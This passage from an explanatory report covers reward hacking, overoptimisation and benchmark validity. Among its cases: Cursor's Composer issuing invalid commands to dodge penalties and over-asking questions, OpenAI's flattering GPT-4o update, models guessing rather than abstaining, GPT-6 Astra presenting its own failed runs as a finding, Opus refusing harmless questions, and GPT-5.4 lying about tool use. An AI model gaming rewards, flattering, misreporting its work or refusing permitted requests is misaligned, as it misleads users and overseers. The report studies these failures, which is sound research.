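Another test by Sun and colleagues comes closer to separating the source of the answers from their quality. After Zephyr's first round on UltraFeedback, they trained it on answers from Llama-3, which had a slightly higher win rate than Zephyr at that point. Zephyr's length-corrected win rate rose by 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 when it trained on its own answers. This suggests that a model's own answers have some advantage apart from their quality. However, the uncorrected win rates were almost equal, at 37.0 and 36.9 per cent, so the advantage depends on correcting for length.

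The two studies are compatible. EuroLLM could already follow instructions, and the alternative to its own answers was a smaller model's, so the rule would probably have favoured EuroLLM's own. Zephyr's answers were initially worse than the stored ones, so it had more to learn from them. DAgger follows the same order, training first on the expert's demonstrations and then on the states that the model reaches.

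### Cursor's coding model

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has applied both parts of this approach to its coding model, Composer. A user describes a task, and the model reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web over many steps. A harness is the software that gives the model these tools and carries out its commands.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model by reinforcement learning in the same harness that customers use, with equivalent tools. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the better ones. The problems imitate common requests from users. Cursor checks progress on tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions, which tend to have shorter instructions and need much larger changes than tasks in public benchmarks. It reports large gains over earlier versions, but doesn't test the effect of training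 in a different harness, so how much the matching harness contributed is unknown.

Keeping the data on-policy takes some engineering. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues explain in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) that a language model's output is very sensitive to changes in its parameters, so attempts by an older version can quickly become poor training data. A long coding attempt may still be running when the next version is ready, so Cursor updates the model mid-attempt and the newer version writes the later steps.

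Even a perfect copy of the harness leaves out the user. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an undated company post, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues identify the user as the hardest part of the setting to simulate. A training system can run the same commands on the same kind of computer, but it can't easily reproduce how a person will react to an edit, clarify a vague request or lose patience. Other models can simulate users, but any errors in their behaviour end up in the training data.

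The company's solution is to train the model on its interactions with real users. It collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests whether the new version has got worse, and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version in training or one very close to it.

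In A/B tests of an earlier version, Composer 1.5, this training made the model's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the user's code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and delays by 10.3 per cent. The company reported these figures itself, without giving the number of users or the margin of error. The measures are also proxies, since an edit with a bug can stay in the code because nobody has noticed the bug.

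Live training also exposed flaws in the reward. At first, the company discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. The company fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Another part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. The model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many, and the rate of editing fell sharply. The company noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

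Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users notice when they don't get what they asked for. This is plausible for failures that users can see, such as when a model stops editing. User reactions are a weaker safeguard against faults that appear months later or answers that please users without helping them.

Longer tasks will also make the five-hour cycle harder to maintain. Users now typically react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before anyone checks the result. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge finished work. But if a task takes six hours, a newer version may already be in use by the time the user responds. The company would then have to release versions less often or train on the behaviour of an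 older version.

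## What goes wrong when language models are trained for approval or test scores?

Before any training on people's approval, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss on each token is −log of the probability it gave that token. Suppose a person's summary reads "The bridge will close on Friday". If the model gives "close" and "shut" 50 per cent each, its loss on "close" is log 2, or 0.69. Its loss on "Friday" is the same if it gives "Friday" and "Monday" 50 per cent each, although writing "Monday" would send drivers to a closed bridge and writing "shut" would do no harm.

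*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one reason why predicting human writing is only a proxy for writing well. Another is that the loss rewards imitating everyone's text, including the bad summaries. A third is that in use the model has to continue its own text, instead of a person's as in training.

### Training on word overlap

An early alternative was to train on a score for the whole summary. ROUGE is a family of scores that compare a summary with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the individual words they share, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come in between. Because ROUGE-1 ignores order, "Friday on close will bridge the" would get a perfect score against "The bridge will close on Friday".

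Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on news articles in three ways: by predicting the next word of the reference, by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and by a mix of the two. People then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
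|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

A team choosing by ROUGE-1 would have picked the least readable model. Its summaries often ended in fragments. Its summary of an article about a Formula One race included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." but scored 50, while the next-word model's summary of the same article scored 41.58.

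The mixed training did best with readers, probably because the two proxies have different faults. A string of fragments can share many words with the reference, but it is very unlikely as English, so the next-word loss penalises it.

### Training on people's preferences

Stiennon and colleagues trained on human judgements instead. They paid people to compare two summaries of the same Reddit post and choose the better one. They then trained a reward model to give each summary a score r, using the loss log(1 + e^(−(r of the better summary − r of the worse one))). Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train a summariser on this reward:

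reward = r − λ × log(P/P₀)

As in Direct Preference Optimization, P and P₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the same text. The constant λ sets how heavily the reward penalises moving away from the starting model.

People preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to predict the users' summaries. Part of the improvement came from the new summaries being longer, and adjusting for length lowered the preference for them by about 5 points. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to spend as much on collecting excellent summaries to imitate, so their experiment doesn't show which use of the money is better.

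ROUGE became less useful as the models improved. It matched people's choices on about 57 per cent of pairs from the next-word models, but only about 50 per cent of pairs from the preference-trained ones, which is no better than chance. The reward model matched people's choices on 62 per cent of the pairs from the preference-trained models.

But the reward model had faults too. When people edited summaries to make them better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also trained several summarisers against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. As the penalties weakened, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher predicted scores went with lower human preference.

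### How far can a team push a reward model?

*Overoptimisation* means pushing a proxy so far that the real objective stops improving or gets worse. Measuring it carefully takes far more human judgements than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

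They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, which leaves the model unchanged, has it write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the answers had moved from the starting model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(P/P₀) over the new answers. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. They wrote d for its square root, so d is about 1.2 for n = 10, 1.9 for n = 100 and 2.4 for n = 1,000. The gold scores fitted these curves:

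- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The constant α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both constants depend on the proxy and the method. R peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

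With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the gain is still 1.16. Reinforcement learning can go wrong faster. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, also invented, its gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5. Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps without a KL penalty. Since d is the square root of KL, a run twice as long would reach d = 9, where the gain is only 1.1.

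Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Collecting more comparisons also helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty like Stiennon's did no better than stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

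They attribute most of the decline to optimisation producing answers unlike those the proxy learned from, just as the straight line failed outside its range. Collecting fresh comparisons on the new answers and retraining the proxy should therefore help. They calculate that splitting a run into k rounds adds βd log k to the final score if α and β stay the same throughout. In the example above, two rounds add about 1.2 and four add about 2.5, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each round.

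### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Direct Preference Optimization and related methods have the same problem, even though they have no separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell, following Gao's curve for reinforcement learning. A curve of the best-of-n type fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the shape. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline.

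*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and examined how the number of comparisons affects the gain. In the paper's mathematical model, the best possible gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so increasing it from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40 per cent. The measurements fitted this prediction closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy). Growth in proportion to the logarithm itself fitted almost as well (0.990), but growth in proportion to the number of comparisons fitted much worse (0.571).

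Aouad and colleagues' theory also gives a rule for how far to optimise: the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons would justify searching at most about ten times as many answers. They haven't tested the rule with human judgements or on a model whose weights change during training.

Many companies now use a language model as the judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of judge to choose the better of two short stories. One kind reasoned in writing before deciding, and the other gave only its verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of human stories. But when each judge supplied the preferences for training a story-writing model, the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated model in seven of eight matched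 settings.

A writer trained with one reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the last step measured, below the 542 of a writer trained with an off-the-shelf judge. A separate experiment compared versions of a reasoning judge saved during its own training. The version with 79.2 per cent accuracy on stored stories trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3 per cent, so choosing between them by accuracy would have produced a worse writer.

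The gold model here was a verdict-only judge, so it may have favoured writers trained by verdict-only judges. Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, which is too close to half to show which side wrote better. High ratings didn't guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the verdict-only side opened with the same line.

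More optimisation can still improve results, though. When Raychev and colleagues loosened the limit on how far a writer model could move from its starting point, its peak rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100. A team that stops as soon as it worries about overoptimisation could miss most of the available improvement.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the most severe recent decline, in a model trained on legal questions. Reinforcement learning raised the model's proxy reward, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a smaller test had already dropped from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the recorded KL divergence was still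 below 0.01. A tight limit on KL therefore doesn't protect against a reward that is wrong from the start.

### Choosing answers and editing prompts

Gao's curve predicts that best-of-n will eventually do harm, but not how often teams will reach that point. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for that point on tasks where a computer can check the answers, so they needed no gold model. They combined 13 reward models with five tasks and chose among 32 answers to each question. The answers with the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them in code generation.

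In three of the six, selection was harmful from the start, and picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave 8 to 17 percentage points fewer correct answers than picking one at random. In another, choosing between two programs helped slightly, but choosing among 32 was 6 points worse than choosing between two.

Ordinary tests of reward models can miss such faults because they average over all answers. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent of scores almost half the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 0.47), but those answers hardly affect an average. Gui and colleagues measured correctness among the top-scoring answers on half of the data, used it to limit the number of candidates, and tested the limit on the other half. This raised accuracy by about 9 points in the six bad combinations, and by less than 1 point over all 65. The reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy was nearly as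 good at predicting where a limit would help. These results do not show that searching more than 32 answers is safe.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a related remedy, HedgeTune, which adjusts how strongly the proxy score influences the choice of response instead of always picking the top-scoring one, as plain best-of-n does. HedgeTune did better than best-of-n in the paper's experiments.

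Changing a prompt can also exploit a judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in commercial use that finds defects and explains its reasoning. An automatic edit to its prompt made the explanations use vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The share that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision at finding defects did not improve. An engineer can read a changed prompt but not changed parameters, though Wahi points out that a small edit may have effects that are hard to foresee.

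### The flattering ChatGPT update

In Gao's experiment, the gold model is right by definition. Real people sometimes approve of answers that don't serve them, and a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would score those answers highly too.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published a week later, reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

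The update combined several changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, more recent data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings were a sensible signal to add, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

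A small change in the weight given to user ratings can change which answer training favours. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward and 2 points lower on user ratings. If the ratings are added to the main reward with a weight of 0.4, the frank answer is ahead by 0.2. Raising the weight to 0.6 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, and training then keeps pushing the model towards it.

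OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI launched the new version despite these concerns and later called that decision "the wrong call".

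By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the A/B tests look good and nobody can measure the problem exactly. The company also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on checks, and add an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a full release.

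OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the user ratings may have contributed less than the other changes. The failure in testing is more certain. The A/B test measured nearly the same thing as the new reward, whether users liked the answers, so it was poorly suited to reveal that users were approving of the wrong thing. The testers' judgement was less precise but didn't have this flaw.

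### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Test scores can also teach a model to behave badly. Some errors are unavoidable after the first stage of training. For example, if nothing in the training text distinguishes a person's true birthday from other dates, a model that names a date will often be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models still state falsehoods confidently after later training, instead of saying "I don't know", partly because most tests give them no reason to admit uncertainty.

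Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing always raises the average score. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), by the same rule as for the spam filter's threshold. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75 per cent.

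Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and gets 8 of them right, so it scores 68 under the usual scoring, which doesn't penalize its 32 wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score 68 − 96 = −28, and the model that abstains would still score 60.

OpenAI gave an example when it announced the paper. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

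*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests programming. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a separate test for false statements would do little as long as these tests keep rewarding guesses. They want the scoring of the existing tests changed.

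### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of abstaining, as a share of the factual questions they do not answer correctly. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

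These rates leave out how much each model knows. A model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10 has a rate of 60 per cent. One that knows 50 and guesses wrongly on 10 of the other 50 gives more wrong answers but has a rate of only 20 per cent. A wrong answer also isn't always a guess, since a model may have learned something false with no sign that it is false.

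The range from 4 to 59 per cent is evidence against part of Kalai and colleagues' argument. They write that changing how the main tests are scored is the only way to solve the problem. But all these companies compete on much the same tests, and one of them has released a model that rarely guesses, so a developer can evidently reduce guessing without waiting for the leaderboards to change. The figures are compatible with the rest of the argument, because a model that abstains more may still score lower than its rivals.

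Penalties for wrong answers work as intended only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model that is 80 per cent sure of its answers will still give them. If only 60 per cent of them are right, it will lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chances of being right. It says one cause is training on human approval, which can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. If so, changing how tests are scored would not remove all of the pressure to guess.

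If the penalty for wrong answers is too large, a model could also learn to avoid questions it could have answered. *Better Call Reward* describes its legal model's behaviour as "strategic abstention", so a model can also exploit a reward by declining to answer. The right penalty depends on the use. Someone looking for possible shop names loses little from a bad suggestion, while a nurse checking a dose may be much better off with no answer than with a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in each question's instructions, so that the same model can learn to answer freely or cautiously depending on the use.

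## Do tests of language models predict how they behave in use?

Most public tests of language models, known as benchmarks, give the model a complete written task and score the answer automatically. In use, a person has to describe the task and decide whether the answer is good enough, and may make much the same request many times. A model with a high benchmark score can still do badly at any of these points.

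### Chatbots as medical helpers

In February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a randomised trial with 1,298 British participants that tested whether chatbots help people make medical decisions. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* reports that the researchers worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening haemorrhage. Participants imagined being the patient, tried to identify the condition, and chose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any other source, such as a web search.

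Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and the right next step 56.3 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in about a third of cases and chose the right next step in less than 44 per cent, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Neither result was better than the control group's. The next step matters more to a patient, and the drop there was smaller, but mainly because the models weren't very good at choosing it on their own.

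Some of the loss happened during the conversation and some after it. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of its conversations, so people often saw the right answer and didn't use it. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that users often didn't know what to tell the model and couldn't separate the good advice in its replies from the bad. Small differences in wording also led to very different answers. AAP's *Not a real doctor* describes two men who asked about a brain bleed. The chatbot urged one to get medical help immediately and told the other to rest in a quiet room.

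Many developers try to catch such problems by having a second language model play the user. When Bean and colleagues did this, the simulated patients identified a relevant condition about 61 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as real people. A simulated patient has access to the whole scenario, so it probably mentions more of the symptoms that matter, and it is less likely to miss the right suggestion in a long reply. A team relying on simulated patients would have noticed the problem but badly underestimated it.

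The three models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger. Better medical knowledge alone would probably not help much, because the old models already recognised nearly all the conditions when given the full description. A model that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation might help more, but finding out would take a new trial with real people. Cursor avoids having to simulate users by training on live use, but that is much harder to justify when a mistake can kill a patient.

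### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model edits the project's code, and an automated grader runs tests to see whether the edit solved the problem. In a real project, a *maintainer*, one of the people who decide what goes into the code, also has to accept the change. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines how much difference this makes. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes by five models. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

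Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50 per cent. On this scale, acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the share of changes that passed the tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

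The 68 per cent is uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. The true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower, which would put the model in the example between 44 and 59 per cent. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty. But the gap would have to shrink a great deal to disappear, and without any adjustment it was 35 points.

Some of the rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem. METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had only one attempt. A human programmer normally revises a change after the maintainer comments on it, and the 47 human changes had already been through that process. METR's result therefore measures how often a model's first attempt is ready to use, which is what many people take a benchmark score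 to mean.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject a correct solution that works differently. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. This assumption probably made little difference, because when maintainers reviewed a small sample of failed changes covering 27 problems, METR found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

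A company choosing a model may care more about how models compare. The maintainers reviewed 60 passing changes from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the three did about equally well on the tests. Yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. All of these models are at least a year old. METR saw some sign that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer clear among only the models that had led the benchmark when they came out.

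### Tied on benchmarks, apart at work

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index, and has recently begun to compare that index with how well models do Epoch's own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch's staff grade the results against a list of requirements that they would apply to an employee.

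In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead when each met 65 per cent of the requirements in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The index had predicted this tie well, with scores of 164 and 166 for the two models (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also roughly tied on the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent in November tests.

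A gap of 17 points is large, but it comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation, and a few judgements could move it by several points. It shows that a company can't assume two models with matching benchmark averages are interchangeable, though the index may still be useful for ranking models that are further apart. Models with similar test scores can also differ widely in how often they guess.

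A score of 65 per cent also doesn't mean that 65 per cent of the work is ready to use, because missing a single requirement can make the conclusion wrong. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

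None of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task in November. However, Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that kind of chart in its daily work. If a test drops tasks as models master them, failure on every remaining task is a poorer guide to how much of the job the models can do.

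### Right once or right every time

A company that runs a model thousands of times a day needs to know how often the model fails on tasks it can do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this for 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions cover 136 tasks, with four versions of each that differ slightly in names, order or layout.

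Each model answered every question six times. The main score estimates the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four versions four times. Suppose a model gets three versions right every time and the fourth right on five attempts out of six. Its average accuracy across the four versions is 96 per cent, but its score is 33 per cent, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts at the fourth version avoid the wrong answer.

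| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | Four attempts at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than 7 points on one attempt and by 29 points on all 16 attempts. About 4 points of that difference come from Opus 5.5 refusing to answer harmless questions.

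GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time, and it answered 92.4 per cent of questions correctly on all 16 attempts. If its errors were spread at random, the second figure would be only 70 per cent (0.978¹⁶). It was higher because the model nearly always failed on the same few questions. Errors like these are easier to find, since a tester needs to ask each question only once. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions it got right on some attempts.

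Testing a model on one version of a task was a poor check on how it would do on the others. When one of the 12 best models failed any of a task's four versions, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. The Oxford trial's finding about small changes in wording therefore still seems relevant to much newer models. However, these questions are very different from medical ones, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

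Test scores also depend on the model's settings. When Gemini 4 Carbon had less time to reason, its score on all 16 attempts fell from 80.5 to 63.1 per cent. It fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 points on vision tasks. A company that relies on a score from the setting with more reasoning time, then deploys the one with less, has tested a different system from the one its customers will use.

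Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, so models will make fewer errors on ordinary easy requests. Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of the final set's original questions correctly, less than the leading models' average. Nobody asked them the same question repeatedly, so the study didn't measure whether people are more consistent than models.

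### Replaying real conversations

All these tests use tasks that somebody chose. OpenAI has tried to avoid this by testing new models on a random sample of what users really ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, called Deployment Simulation, which works as follows:

1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and automatically removes information that could identify the user.
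2. It cuts each conversation just after one of the user's messages, which leaves out the current model's reply and everything that followed.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of bad behaviour, and another language model grades each reply for kinds the team already knows about.
5. The share of replies with each kind of bad behaviour becomes the forecast for the new model.
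6. After release, the team applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dated August 2025 to March 2026. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the actual rates per 100,000 replies.

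| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very good. A team that saw the first forecast before release would have known that lies about tools were about to triple. The last forecast was too low by a factor of 21. *Calculator hacking*, which means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The automated audit would have found it before that model's release.

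### Are the forecasts better than the alternatives?

OpenAI already tested new models on hard prompts, picked from real conversations because earlier models had responded badly to them. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. In three of the other six cases, the hard prompts gave no forecast because no model had failed on any of those prompts.

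Results on hard prompts can be misleading about how a model behaves in use. For violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1's failure rate on hard prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent, but in real use the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly predicted that the rate in use would fall. A model can get worse at the few requests that were difficult for earlier models while getting better at the far more common ordinary ones.

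The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. Williams and colleagues stress that it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows in advance which categories those will be, and choosing them afterwards puts the simpler forecast at a disadvantage, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor in every one. A fairer conclusion is that the simulation can warn of large changes but also raises some false alarms.

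The timing also weakens the evidence a little. OpenAI filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It later corrected some errors in the comparison. The first forecasts were also closer to the outcomes than the hard prompts were in most categories, but their overall advantage could have been due to chance.

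To find out why some forecasts failed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release. Any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation, since the model and the kind of conversation were the same. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what users asked. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the real software, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a faulty copy of their own software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

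### What replayed conversations leave out

A forecast can match the later measured rate and still be wrong about the behaviour, because the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader misses a certain kind of lie, both numbers will be too low but will still agree. The same problem arises when one flawed process labels both the training and the test data. Some graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, and would miss a deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

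The conversations also contain the old model's earlier replies, and the new model writes only one reply, so the test can't show how a longer conversation between the new model and the user would have gone. A model that flatters a little in each reply might lead users to say things they wouldn't have said to the old model. The driving model tested on recordings of someone else's driving has the same problem.

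In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts. Later turns may add little information about the behaviours OpenAI tracks, or the simulated turns may have been unrealistic, like the simulated patients in the Oxford study.

New abilities will bring new requests that old conversations don't contain. All the releases in the study were versions of GPT-5, so the results don't show how well the method would work after a bigger change. OpenAI suggests using the most recent conversations available, because the rates of some behaviours changed more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next.

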